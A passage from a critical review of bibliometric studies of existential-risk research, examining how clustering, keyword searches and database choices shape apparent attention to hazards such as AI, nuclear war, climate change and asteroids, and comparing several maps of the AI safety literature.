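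The climate change cluster has the most even links to the other clusters, and Jehn and colleagues conclude that it helps to connect the field with broader research on risk. This may be true, but two clusters overlap when they cite the same sources, even if neither cites the other. A paper on farming and one on international law could cite the same climate report without their authors knowing about each other's work. Counting direct citations between clusters would better test whether ideas pass from one to another.

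### Growth and the dip in 2020

The yearly total rose from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Foundations and Governance made up most of the early literature, but the clusters have been more evenly balanced since 2010. Governance's share of the total has declined steadily, and food security first appeared as a subject in 2015.

The filtering may exaggerate this growth. Older papers tend to have shorter reference lists, and a paper written in 2010 could not cite the later works that now link many papers together. Both make it harder for an old paper to reach the cut-off. If the filters removed half of the relevant documents from 2010 and none from 2023, the true rise would be from about 20 to 150. That is still fast growth, at about 17% a year instead of 23%. TERRA's records also show growth, and its volunteers selected publications without considering how many references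 the publications shared.

The dip in 2020 is harder to explain. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers switched to COVID-19, since only the Pandemics cluster grew that year. They cite a 2022 study of the life sciences by Riccaboni and Verginer, who found that the number of papers on COVID-19 rose rapidly in 2020 while the number on all other topics fell.

This is plausible, but the timing doesn't quite fit. Academic papers often take a long time to appear. Jehn and colleagues submitted the review itself in December 2024, and the journal published it more than seven months later, in July 2025. Much of what came out in 2020 must have been written before the pandemic, so a change of subject that spring should have reduced the totals for 2021 at least as much as those for 2020. The life sciences did see a fall within the year, but closing a laboratory stops experiments immediately, while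 philosophers can still finish papers at home.

The Pandemics cluster is also weak evidence that existential-risk researchers switched subjects, because most of its papers use "existential risk" loosely. Health or policy researchers who had never worked on existential risk may have written many of them. The published data should make it fairly easy to test for a switch directly, by checking whether the people who wrote the 2020 pandemic papers had earlier papers in other clusters.

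### Would another team find the same ten?

Another team using the archived data and the same settings should be able to get very similar groups from the software, but they might not keep the same ones or give them the same names. One of the two anonymous referees of the manuscript by Jehn and colleagues made this point, writing that reproductions were "unlikely to produce the exact same results" because so much depended on the authors' subjective judgement. That referee still considered the methods solid and as explicit as they could be. The other referee also found the methods valid, and neither asked for changes to them. Neither report mentions the conflict between the formula and the cut-off, or the clusters that are unaccounted for.

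All nine authors had previous experience in the field, which they needed to recognise relevant work, but which also means they share some of its habits. Five of them, enough for a majority, work at CSER or at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that studies how to feed people after a catastrophe. There is no sign that the five voted as a block, but a panel of public-health researchers and nuclear historians might well have rejected Transhumanism and kept something that this panel removed.

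The review doesn't report how close the votes were or how similar the independent descriptions were. That information would have been useful, given how often TERRA's volunteers disagreed about single publications. Voting on whole clusters avoids thousands of those decisions, but it also removes relevant papers in rejected clusters from the charts and keeps irrelevant papers in accepted ones.

Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that some irrelevant documents remain, but consider the yearly totals a reasonable picture of the trend. That is probably right, as long as the share of irrelevant documents didn't change much over time. The cluster sizes are less reliable, because the problem is clearly worse in Transhumanism and Pandemics than in food security.

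Somebody could estimate the share of irrelevant documents in perhaps a day or two by drawing 100 of the 1,105 documents at random and reading their abstracts. If 30 were irrelevant, the share in the whole collection would be about 30%, give or take 9 percentage points. Reading a few dozen abstracts from each cluster would show roughly which cluster sizes to trust.

### How the reporting compares with the GLOBAL guideline

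There was no widely agreed checklist for reporting a study like this until the year after the review came out, when Ng, Liu and colleagues (2026) published *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)*. They collected 32 possible items, mostly from earlier advice, and asked 145 people, including librarians and bibliometrics specialists, to rate them. Sixteen of these people then met in Berlin to settle the items that had not reached 80% agreement. After some items were merged and 12 users tried the list, the final version had 28 items.

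The guideline did not exist when Jehn and colleagues did their study, but it is a convenient way to see what a reader would still need to know.

| What GLOBAL asks for | What the review reports |
|---|---|
| Full search strategy | The exact OpenAlex query |
| Time frame of data collection | The download date |
| Selection process, with a flow diagram if applicable | A flow chart and the numbers of the rejected clusters, but no explanation of why only ten remain |
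| Data cleaning and its limitations | How the team removed irrelevant documents, but not how they handled duplicates |
| Software and settings | VOSviewer with default clustering values, but no version number |
| Formulas, if applicable | A description in words that conflicts with the explanation of the cut-off |
| Uncertainty, if appropriate | No estimate of how many irrelevant documents remain |
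| Availability of data and code | A public release of both |

The review provides the query, the search date and the archived data, which matter most for repeating the work. With these, someone can start from exactly the same documents, which would be impossible with a fresh search of OpenAlex.

The review may count some works twice. It lists a 2008 work by Cirkovic both in the Foundations cluster and among the unconnected documents. OpenAlex may hold two records for it, one with references and one without. A few duplicates would make little difference, but a large number would inflate the figure of 3,437.

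The experts behind GLOBAL agreed less on some of the items where the review falls short. In the first round, 82% rated the item on formulas as essential, only just above the threshold. The item on uncertainty got 69%, then passed at the Berlin meeting with exactly 80%. The conflict over the cut-off is a good argument for the item on formulas, since one printed equation would have prevented it.

Ng and colleagues stress that GLOBAL covers how to report a study and doesn't judge whether its methods are suitable. None of its 28 items specifically covers agreement between the people who select or label the material, so a team could complete the checklist without reporting whether the vote to drop a cluster was unanimous or five to four.

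## Which hazards get the attention

In the collection that Jehn and colleagues built, about a quarter of each year's documents focus on artificial intelligence, and nearly as many focus on climate change. Nuclear war has no cluster, and hardly any documents cover asteroids or the collapse of ecosystems. In United Nations documents, by contrast, most references to threats to humanity's existence concern nuclear war. Both results can be right, because neither measures how much research exists on each hazard.

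### Eight hazards that most lists include

To judge which hazards are missing, Jehn and colleagues use a 2023 literature review by Sepasspour, which identified the eight hazards that writing on global catastrophic risk most commonly includes. Only four of the eight have clusters.

| Hazard on Sepasspour's list | Where it appears in the 2025 collection |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Its own cluster, about a quarter of each year's documents |
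| Climate change | Its own cluster, a close second |
| Pandemics | Its own cluster, though most papers use "existential risk" loosely |
| Biotechnology | Its own cluster, though several papers aren't about catastrophe |
| Supervolcanic eruptions | Mainly in the food security cluster |
| Nuclear weapons | A few scattered papers, and as a motive for food research |
| Ecological collapse | Almost absent |
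| Asteroids and comets | Almost absent |

A hazard can be on every list and still get little research, because listing it takes little effort. Artificial intelligence ranked below biodiversity loss and asteroids in the scan of surveys for *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, but it is far ahead of both in the 2025 collection. Interest in AI has grown since that scan, but Jehn and colleagues found that the clusters' shares have stayed fairly similar since 2010, so timing probably explains only a small part of the difference.

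The lists also disagree about marginal hazards. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* includes stellar explosions and global authoritarianism. Avin and colleagues include "termination shock", the rapid warming that could follow if a programme to reflect sunlight suddenly stopped. A 2024 exercise by Dal Prá and colleagues identified 15 possible catastrophes, while Kuhlemann argued in 2018 that many such catastrophes share one root cause, overpopulation. A reviewer who started from Kuhlemann's paper would probably report overpopulation as the field's biggest gap.

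### How secure is AI's lead?

A quarter of the roughly 150 documents from 2023 is only about 40. Climate change is close behind, so sorting a few dozen papers differently could change the order.

AI and climate change are the two biggest subjects, but it is unclear which is bigger. Somebody sorting papers by hand would probably put many of the Governance cluster's geoengineering papers under climate change, and that might be enough to put climate change first. But AI papers also turn up in other clusters. In the "reasoning and risk" cluster, for example, most of the documents about a specific hazard deal with AI or other technologies.

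TERRA can't settle the question either. Shackelford and colleagues charted how many relevant publications fell under each of their ten hazard tags by August 2018. Volunteers judged each publication against every tag, so a paper on AI and engineered viruses could count at least twice, and the counts aren't shares of the literature. Nuclear war has no tag of its own, so a high count for war or terrorism could come from papers unrelated to nuclear weapons. Comparing nuclear war with AI would mean going back to the titles and abstracts.

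TERRA shows that some of the gaps in the 2025 collection depend on the method. The concept map of TERRA's better-supported publications had groups for a third world war and for solar flares and impacts. Papers on these subjects were more likely to get into TERRA because its search was broader and didn't require them to share references with the rest of the collection.

### Nuclear war at the United Nations

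In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) searched the UN Digital Library for discussions of existential risks. They found 97 mentions, of which 67 (69%) concerned nuclear war. The other 30 concerned other hazards or existential risk in general.

Jehn and colleagues list several phrases that Boyd and Wilson highlighted, including "ultimate harm", "extinction hazard", "obliteration of humanity" and "annihilation of humanity". These were probably the search terms. If so, they may have favoured nuclear war, because "annihilation of humanity" sounds much more like a phrase from writing on disarmament than from writing on volcanoes. A search for "existential risk" is biased towards AI, because people who study AI use that term more than most.

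Boyd and Wilson conclude that other existential risks get inadequate attention, and they urge UN members to act on AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanic eruptions. They point to existing efforts on nuclear war and near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth) as models. But near-Earth objects account for at most 30 of the 97 mentions, and probably far fewer, so UN documents rarely describe them as an existential risk despite the existing efforts.

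The total of 97 is also tiny for such a large library. The UN has published a great deal on climate change and infectious disease, but very little of it can have used the language of human survival. The 69% therefore reflects when UN authors choose that language, and is a poor measure of how much work the organisation does on each hazard. It is also out of date, because the Pact for the Future, which UN members adopted in 2024, mentions existential risks, so the same search would now find more.

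### What a keyword search measures

The number of papers that a search finds on a hazard depends on two things:

$$\text{papers found} = \text{papers on the hazard} \times \text{share that use the search terms}$$

Suppose there are 10,000 papers on nuclear war and 500 on catastrophes caused by AI. If 0.5% of the nuclear papers and 50% of the AI papers use one of the field's two names, a search for those names finds 50 papers on nuclear war and 250 on AI. AI then appears to get five times as much attention as nuclear war, although it has a twentieth as many papers.

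These numbers are invented, but something similar probably happened in the 2025 collection. Research on nuclear war goes back to 1945, more than half a century before anyone used "existential risk" as a technical term, and its researchers have their own vocabulary and journals. Jehn and colleagues cite two well-known simulations as examples. Coupe and colleagues (2019) modelled how a nuclear war would affect the climate, and Xia and colleagues (2022) used the results to estimate the effects on food supplies. Both studies are highly relevant to global catastrophe, but neither is in the collection.

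Even researchers in the field don't always use its terms. Jehn was also lead author on a 2024 paper about growing seaweed to feed people after a nuclear war. Jehn's own search missed it because it mentions neither global catastrophic risk nor existential risk. Researchers writing technical papers often see no need to repeat the broad argument behind their work, so keyword searches find general discussion more readily than practical research.

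Coupling then acts as a second filter, since a paper that uses the right term but cites only other nuclear research has no link to the rest. The few nuclear papers that passed both filters tend to address the field directly. Scouras (2019) argues that nuclear war clearly qualifies as a global catastrophic risk, but stresses how uncertain the estimates of its effects are. Pearce and Denkenberger (2018) ask how many nuclear weapons a country needs and conclude that 100 would do enough damage to deter any attacker.

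Jehn and colleagues suggest that hazards widely discussed only in the last two decades, such as AI, are more likely to become connected with the field. This fits AI and nuclear war but not climate change, which they say scientists have studied for about as long as nuclear war. The size of the climate literature could explain the exception. If only 0.1% of 200,000 climate change papers used the field's terms, that would still be 200 papers, four times as many as in the nuclear example.

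Jehn and colleagues explain the scarcity of asteroid papers differently. They say research has shown that a catastrophic impact is unlikely any time soon and that its effects would resemble those of a supervolcano or a nuclear winter. That is a good reason not to start many new studies, but it can't fully explain the scarcity, because the collection also omits almost all of the asteroid research from past decades. As with nuclear war, the specialists have their own field and little reason to adopt another field's vocabulary.

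### The dispute over why AI leads

The preprint of the 2025 review by Jehn and colleagues attributed AI's large share to the field having started with a focus on advanced AI. One of the manuscript's two referees called this potentially misleading. The referee said that the 2002 paper that introduced the term "existential risk" has only one paragraph on AI, and that the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks* has one chapter on AI and much more on nuclear and natural hazards. The referee agreed that concern about AI had helped shape the modern field, but traced the field's longer history to nuclear weapons. In the referee's view, the focus on AI came later, after people had studied the subject more, and is very unlikely to change given recent progress in AI.

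Jehn and colleagues revised the passage. In the published version, they trace thinking about global catastrophe to nuclear war and accept that the 2002 paper mentions AI only in passing. They add that much of the early work under the name of existential or global catastrophic risk gave major attention to AI, and that this attention has intensified over time.

The new version improves on the preprint by separating two questions that the preprint treated as one. The atomic bomb did much to raise concern about human extinction, but the people who first adopted the new terms were often interested in AI, and a search for those terms will mostly find work by people who adopted them.

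The claim that the attention has intensified is less convincing. The number of AI papers has risen, but so has the total number of papers in the collection, and Jehn and colleagues say elsewhere in the review that the proportions have changed little since 2010. Citations fit the referee's account somewhat better. *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AI, has more citations than the 2002 paper, the 2008 book or *The Precipice*. It came out 12 years after the founding paper, which suggests that AI became prominent after the field had begun.

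Vocabulary may matter as much as history. In 2005, someone writing about nuclear catastrophe could call the subject deterrence, arms control or nuclear winter, while someone worried that AI might kill everyone had few established terms, one of which was "existential risk". If so, AI's share should be lower among papers that say only "global catastrophic risk", a term less closely tied to AI. Running the two searches separately would test this and take much less work than the original review.

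### High warming: a gap inside one hazard

Even a hazard with a large literature can have neglected parts. In *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) tried to measure one such gap by comparing how likely different amounts of global warming are with how often climate reports mention them. Their software counted every temperature written in a form like "3 °C" in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. It covered the main volumes of the Fifth Assessment Report and the special reports published up to 2020.

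They took the probabilities from Wagner and Weitzman (2015), who estimated the chance of each level of warming for a given concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, in parts per million (ppm). The next table uses 700 ppm, a level that many scenarios without strong new climate policies pass by 2100.

| Warming | Probability at 700 ppm | Share of temperature mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 °C or more | About two-thirds | Just over 10% |
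| 6 °C or more | 10% | Less than 1% |

More than half of all mentions were of 1.5 °C. The count probably overstates attention to extreme warming, because many mentions of higher temperatures refer to something else. One volume mentions 8 °C three times, but one of those mentions is about local warming in the Arctic and another is about the temperature at which salmon do best.

However, the size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of 700 ppm. Jehn and colleagues also tried 550 ppm, which they say the world would reach if governments carried out the policies and plans they had announced by 2020. At that level, the mentions and the probabilities overlap once the IPCC's special report on 1.5 °C is left out. Leaving it out is reasonable because governments had asked for a report on that temperature. The 2021 paper's description of research on warming of 3 °C and above as "severely neglected"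 is therefore fair only if emissions turn out to be high.

*Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up, extended the count to earlier and later reports. The first four assessments gave roughly equal space to warming above and below 2 °C, but the fifth and sixth concentrated much more on the lower range. Only 14% of temperature mentions in the sixth were above 2 °C. The likely cause is the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which governments aimed to keep warming well below 2 °C and if possible to 1.5 °C.

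That cause is also a problem for the method, because a sentence that restates the Paris target counts as a mention of 1.5 °C even if it involves no research on the effects of 1.5 °C of warming. The method can also miss research on high warming, because climate scientists often name a scenario instead of a temperature. Many studies of climate impacts use the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5, which implies a little over 4 °C by 2100. A study of wheat harvests under RCP8.5 adds nothing to the count unless its authors or the IPCC's also write out the temperature.

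Jehn and colleagues noted in 2021 that the IPCC itself had described estimates of the total impact of warming above 3 °C as rare, which gives the count some outside support. They also saw a similar pattern when they searched Web of Science and Google Scholar, though the searches returned too many false hits to give reliable figures. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that estimates of the total damage from high warming are scarce, but much weaker evidence that research on high warming in general is scarce.

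### From few papers to neglect

The warming studies at least compare attention with probability, which counts of papers per hazard don't do. Calling a hazard neglected also requires some idea of how bad it would be and how much relevant work uses other terms for it.

Suppose hazard A has a 1% chance of happening this century and would kill 10% of the world's 8 billion people. Hazard B has a 0.01% chance and would kill everyone. The expected number of deaths is 8 million for A and 0.8 million for B. If A has 500 papers and B has 50, each has about 62 papers per million expected deaths, so B is no more neglected than A by this measure, even though it has a tenth as many papers.

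Now suppose the search found the same 500 papers on A and 50 on B, but missed another 2,000 on A because they use different words. A then has about 312 papers per million expected deaths, five times as many as B. Anyone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent will think B deserves far more research still.

How severe a hazard looks also depends on whether the question is about extinction or catastrophe in general. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment people live in and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time. A nuclear war could kill billions without meeting these conditions. It would be one of the worst global catastrophic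 risks but perhaps a modest extinction risk, so two researchers could agree on all the facts about nuclear war and still disagree about whether it is neglected.

The case that asteroids are neglected is weak. A large impact is unlikely, specialists already work on the problem, and some of the most useful research doesn't mention asteroids. An impact that size could block sunlight with dust, so a study of how to grow food after a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war would also help after an impact. Jehn and colleagues' method puts such a study in the food security cluster, although the study is relevant to at least three hazards.

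There is plenty of research on nuclear war, but most of it has no links to the work on other catastrophes, so researchers in each area may be missing results that the other already has. Jehn and colleagues also found no documents that looked explicitly at conflict between great powers as a global catastrophic risk, although political scientists have long studied such conflict.

Ecosystem collapse is harder to judge. Jehn and colleagues call it surprisingly under-researched "from a GCR perspective", and they need that qualifier because ecologists publish a huge amount on damaged ecosystems. Judging neglect requires knowing how much of that work covers what would happen to people worldwide if several major ecosystems failed at once. Someone would have to read a sample of papers from ecology journals to find out, because the relevant ones may share no phrase to search for. If very few papers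 in the sample address the question, ecosystem collapse would be a stronger case of neglect than asteroids or nuclear war.

AI could be neglected too, even though it has the largest share of the collection. That share is only about 40 documents a year, which is very little if the risk is anywhere near as large as many of their authors believe. But much of the technical work on AI risk appears on forums and other sites that OpenAlex doesn't index, so there is certainly more research than the cluster includes.

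## Maps of the AI safety literature

Researchers who work on AI risk publish a lot on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on making AI systems do what people intend, as well as on company websites and preprint servers. *Unintentional AI safety research*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, cites a 2022 survey in which about half of respondents called the forum their primary platform for sharing research. Scopus and Web of Science don't index the forum's posts, and Google Scholar doesn't collect citations to them.

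Several people have therefore built separate collections for AI safety. They range from about 600 to about 45,000 items, mostly because "AI safety" can mean anything from preventing human extinction to making a car's vision system reliable.

### A database based on motive

In *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel and Deibel (2020) collected research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that could change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. They wanted to help donors compare organisations and to give later reviewers a list to start from.

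Riedel and Deibel included a paper only if it helped with the challenge of getting good outcomes from TAI and was written for that reason. It didn't have to mention TAI, but they left it out if they thought it would have been written without that motive. This rule excludes most papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model, because people also study these for everyday reasons. They also excluded popular writing and any blog posts that weren't well known in the field, but they didn't require peer review.

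The rule keeps the list close to the concerns of existential-risk research, but it requires guessing why somebody wrote a paper, which Riedel and Deibel admit is subjective. Two papers with the same useful result could be judged differently because one came from a safety institute and the other from a car manufacturer.

The first version had about 930 items. Riedel and Deibel tried to be comprehensive only for about 360 of them, the papers, books and reports that 17 safety-focused organisations produced from 2016 to 2020. They asked the organisations for any missing work, and almost all replied. The other 570 or so items were older works, web posts and research from elsewhere.

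The count of output by organisation splits the credit for each item equally among the organisations behind it, so a paper from two organisations adds half a paper to each total. The largest contributors of technical work were the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and OpenAI. The count leaves out private research, which is a serious problem for measuring the output of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, because by 2020 it no longer published by default.

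The counts for 2019 and 2020 show how much grey literature can matter.

| Technical safety research included | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional formats, the 17 organisations | 73 | 50 |
| Traditional formats, all organisations | 92 | 82 |
| With web posts as well | 125 | 161 |

Output fell by about a third on the first definition and rose by more than a quarter on the last. Riedel and Deibel couldn't explain the fall. They released the database in December 2020, before some of that year's papers had reached the organisations' lists, which could have contributed, but work on governance and strategy showed no similar drop. Researchers may also have moved from papers to posts, which would lower the total in any index that excludes forums. The evidence for this is weak, since Riedel and Deibel describe their coverage of blog posts as haphazard.

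The database seems to have had little maintenance. Riedel and Deibel added a licence in May 2021, and somebody released an app for searching it that August, but nobody has answered a reader's question about further updates. The database is still a good source for research from 2016 to 2020.

### Forum posts and preprints together

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) gave forum posts a much larger place in *Researching Alignment Research*. They wanted to make the field easier for newcomers to understand. The project came out of the sixth AI Safety Camp, a programme for people early in their careers, according to the forum version of the study, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*.

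Their two main sources were the Alignment Forum, with 2,138 posts, and arXiv, with 707 papers. About a quarter of these 2,845 documents were on arXiv. This is the best estimate their data offer of the share published academically, but it is rough because some arXiv papers never reach a journal or conference. These counts also don't measure each source's share of the research, since a typical post contains less work than a typical paper.

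Kirchner and colleagues sorted the documents by subject using SPECTER, a language model trained on scientific papers. SPECTER represents each whole text as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. Two documents can be close together even if they use different words, which was impossible on TERRA's concept map because it relied on word counts.

The team then used UMAP, the same flattening method as TERRA's map, and an algorithm called k-means. With k-means, somebody first chooses the number of groups. The algorithm places that many centres among the documents, assigns each document to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its documents, and repeats until little changes. Kirchner and colleagues settled on five groups:

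- agent alignment, about systems that take actions in an environment
- alignment foundations, about the basic concepts and theory
- tool alignment, about systems such as language models that turn an input into an output
- AI governance
- value alignment, about learning what people want and acting on it

These are sensible subjects, but the algorithm would have produced five groups from almost any collection. The group sizes also add up to 3,201, 356 more than the two main sources contain, so the clustering must have included other documents or counted some twice.

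Their first graph showed arXiv publications falling in recent years. The team traced the fall to a fault in the data, which they corrected in the published dataset. This is the second apparent decline in AI safety papers from around this time that may have resulted from how people collected the papers.

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a classifier to spot new alignment papers. Its area under the curve was 0.75, which means it ranks a randomly chosen alignment paper above a randomly chosen other paper three times out of four, compared with half the time for random guessing. They accepted papers that scored above 75%, a fairly strict cut-off that favours precision over recall.

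Volunteers at StampyAI, a project that answers questions about AI safety, later took over the paper's dataset and expanded it to 14,271 documents, including entire blogs and video transcripts. On the page for the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, they warn that the LessWrong posts give too much weight to "doom and existential risk". That emphasis is a problem for training a chatbot, but it makes the collection unusually relevant to existential-risk research.

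The newest files in StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* were nine months old in August 2024. A maintainer said in 2026 that the public copy was out of date and that the code for collecting documents was more useful. Running that code is a better way to get current posts than downloading the files.

### Two phrases in Scopus

*Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Rahim and Hassan, 2025) analyses 608 publications from 1995 to 20 June 2025, found by searching the titles, abstracts and keywords of Scopus records for "AI safety" or "safe AI". Of these, 496 (81.58%) date from 2021 or later. The yearly total rose from 38 in 2020 to 198 in 2024.

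The recent growth is surely real, but the search must have missed a lot of early safety research that used other terms or appeared outside Scopus. It found exactly 100 publications for 2016 to 2020, while Riedel and Deibel found about 360 for the same years from only 17 organisations, under a stricter definition of the subject.

The search also returned work on other subjects, including a review of methods for estimating the charge and condition of aircraft batteries, which is among the 20 most cited publications. Azmi and colleagues describe removing unrelated documents, but they give 608 as both the number retrieved for screening and the number analysed, so it is unclear whether they removed any.

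Azmi and colleagues' subject figures are also misleading. They report that computer science makes up 40.30% of the publications, but this is its share of all subject labels, and a publication can have several. Computer science is on 455 of the 608 records, or 75%. The social sciences are on 77, or about 13%, nearly twice the reported 6.82%. The field is heavily technical on either calculation, but their figure of about 13.6% of publications for the humanities and social sciences together is too low unless nearly all the records with one of those labels also have the other.

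### Safety and ethics as separate camps

People who work on bias, privacy and discrimination in AI often call their subject AI ethics. Some of them see the focus on existential risk as a distraction from harm that is already happening, while some safety researchers find ethics recommendations too vague to build into a system. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure how separate the two groups are by looking at who writes papers together.

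Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. In a test on 225 papers with known subjects, the safety keywords matched 91% of the safety papers, but also 41% of the papers they should have left out. The ethics keywords matched 80% of the ethics papers and 56% of those they should have left out. Roytburg and Miller therefore used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to screen the roughly 11,800 papers that passed the keyword search, keeping those whose main subject was safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

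The second filter seems accurate. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions. One agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113, and they agreed with each other on 111. Roytburg and Miller report the agreement between the two people as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925. But 111 divided by 120 is exactly 0.925, so the figure is almost certainly the plain rate of agreement, which, unlike kappa, is not corrected for chance.

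They then labelled papers by keyword. A paper with only safety keywords was "pure safety", one with only ethics keywords was "pure ethics", and one with both was "mixed". Only 609 papers (9.5%) were mixed. This share is probably too low, because a paper with a single keyword always counts as pure. Some keywords are also debatable. "Testing" and "validation" are on the safety list, while "AI governance" is on the ethics list, even though many people who study AI governance worry about extinction.

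#### What the 83% includes

As their main result, Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers were between people in the same camp. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

The overall share of links that fall within a camp is higher than either camp's own share because a link between the camps counts once in the total but lowers both separate figures. Suppose there are 1,000 links between pairs of safety researchers. If these are 73.5% of all links involving safety researchers, there are about 361 links between the camps. Those 361 are the remaining 31.8% of the ethics researchers' links, so there are about 773 links within ethics. That makes 1,773 links within a camp out of 2,134, or 83.1%.

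This calculation has no category for mixed authors, although they were 51% of the people in the network. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused" on one subject, but that can't be right. By their definitions, a pure safety author has written only pure safety papers and a pure ethics author only pure ethics papers, so no paper could link the two camps. The calculation must have counted at least some mixed authors as safety or ethics authors, perhaps according to which keywords they used more.

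Some separation clearly exists, since 83% of links fall within a camp, compared with about 51% if links formed at random between two camps with these numbers of links. But part of this gap comes from the labelling, because authors get their labels from the same papers that link them. Two people who always publish together will have the same label, whatever they study. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors, which doesn't correct for this, because the shuffled labels no longer have to match within such pairs. A fairer test would label the authors in each linked pair using only papers they wrote without each other.

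#### How few people connect the camps

According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics, and Roytburg and Miller repeat this in the 2026 conference version. But the underlying table covers authors rather than papers. It ranks them by number of co-authors and shows how many of the shortest collaboration chains between safety and ethics researchers pass through those at the top.

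| Authors at the top of the ranking | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

When the "safety" and "ethics" labels are shuffled, 86.4% of the co-authorship chains still pass through the top 5% of authors. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people have written with a great many others. It is very weak evidence of a divide between safety and ethics.

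Distances between authors are better evidence. About 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher are connected within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, which is a real but modest difference. Pairs of ethics researchers are connected even less often, at 15.0%.

Co-authorship also can't show why people work apart. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) summarises work by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who distinguish three possible relationships between the two communities: open confrontation, disengagement, and peaceful coexistence in separate compartments. All three would produce few joint papers. Citations might help tell them apart, since people who argue tend to cite each other.

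### Newer maps from 2026

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database that its author, a former quantitative trader new to the field, built with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Claude first found about 350 papers by searching. The author then collected about 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them, and Claude read and summarised the roughly 3,000 it was confident were about AI safety. Later additions brought the database to close to 4,000 papers.

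Citation searching can find papers that use unexpected words, which neither Azmi and colleagues nor Roytburg and Miller could do. But the results depend on the first 350 papers, and very new papers may not have three of the right references. The author acknowledges that the method misses most blog posts and anything outside arXiv. Readers quickly noticed that the results included nothing from Distill, an online journal that published important early work on how neural networks work internally.

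The title is therefore an exaggeration, but the database is probably the most convenient of these collections for finding a recent paper on a particular technique. The author got the impression that most of the papers do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

*A genealogy of AI safety* is a history of the field built from 323 events, such as new organisations, grants and important papers, between 2005 and June 2026. Work on foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 (six of nine) to 6% in 2024–2026 (about five of 82, excluding grants), while technical work rose to about 60%. The share of philosophical work therefore fell sharply, although the number of such events barely changed. The author warns that the numbers reflect how thoroughly each period was searched.

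The same project's counts of arXiv papers by subject show how hard it is to keep a definition of safety research fixed. Papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. The method began as safety research and became a standard part of building chatbots. A collection that includes all 1,777 papers will show rapid growth in safety research, but Riedel and Deibel's test of motive would probably exclude most of them.

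### From 600 papers to 45,000

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific research, has the highest count of AI safety articles. It trained a machine-learning model to find articles matching a deliberately broad definition of AI safety. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that the researchers chose not to limit the definition to existential risks. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gives a total of about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. The country figures in ETO's *AI safety* imply roughly 56,000 for 2019 to 2024.

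| Collection | What counts | Years | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azmi and colleagues | Scopus records with "AI safety" or "safe AI" | 1995 to June 2025 | 608 |
| Riedel and Deibel | Research motivated by transformative AI | Mostly 2016–2020 | About 930 |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Alignment Forum posts and arXiv papers on alignment | To 2022 | 2,845 |
| Roytburg and Miller | Conference papers with safety keywords, including mixed ones | 2020–2025 | 3,483 |
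| *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* | Papers Claude judged to be about safety, mostly found through citations | Since 2020 | Close to 4,000 |
| ETO | Anything close to safety, security and related concerns | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 |

The different periods explain only a little of the range. For 2018 to 2023 alone, Azmi and colleagues count 266 publications, so ETO's total is about 170 times as large. Growth depends much less on the definition. Between 2018 and 2023, the yearly count rose by 312% in ETO's data and by 353%, from 19 to 86, in the data of Azmi and colleagues.

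Nobody has measured what share of each collection concerns existential risk. The share is probably highest in Riedel and Deibel's database, because of its rule about motive, and in the collections with many forum posts. In the Scopus study, "existential risk" isn't among the 20 most common keywords. The 20th has 25 uses, so at most 25 of the 608 records, about 4%, list "existential risk" as a keyword. More records may discuss it, and two of the 20 most cited have titles about threats to human existence or global catastrophe.

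It is harder to tell whether the conference papers concern existential risk. "Existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" are just two of Roytburg and Miller's 114 safety keywords, which also include "explainability" and "distributional shift" (when a system meets data unlike its training data). *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), an earlier Georgetown map, similarly covered robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Such research could help to prevent a catastrophe, but it is also useful for making everyday systems, such as medical scanners, more reliable.

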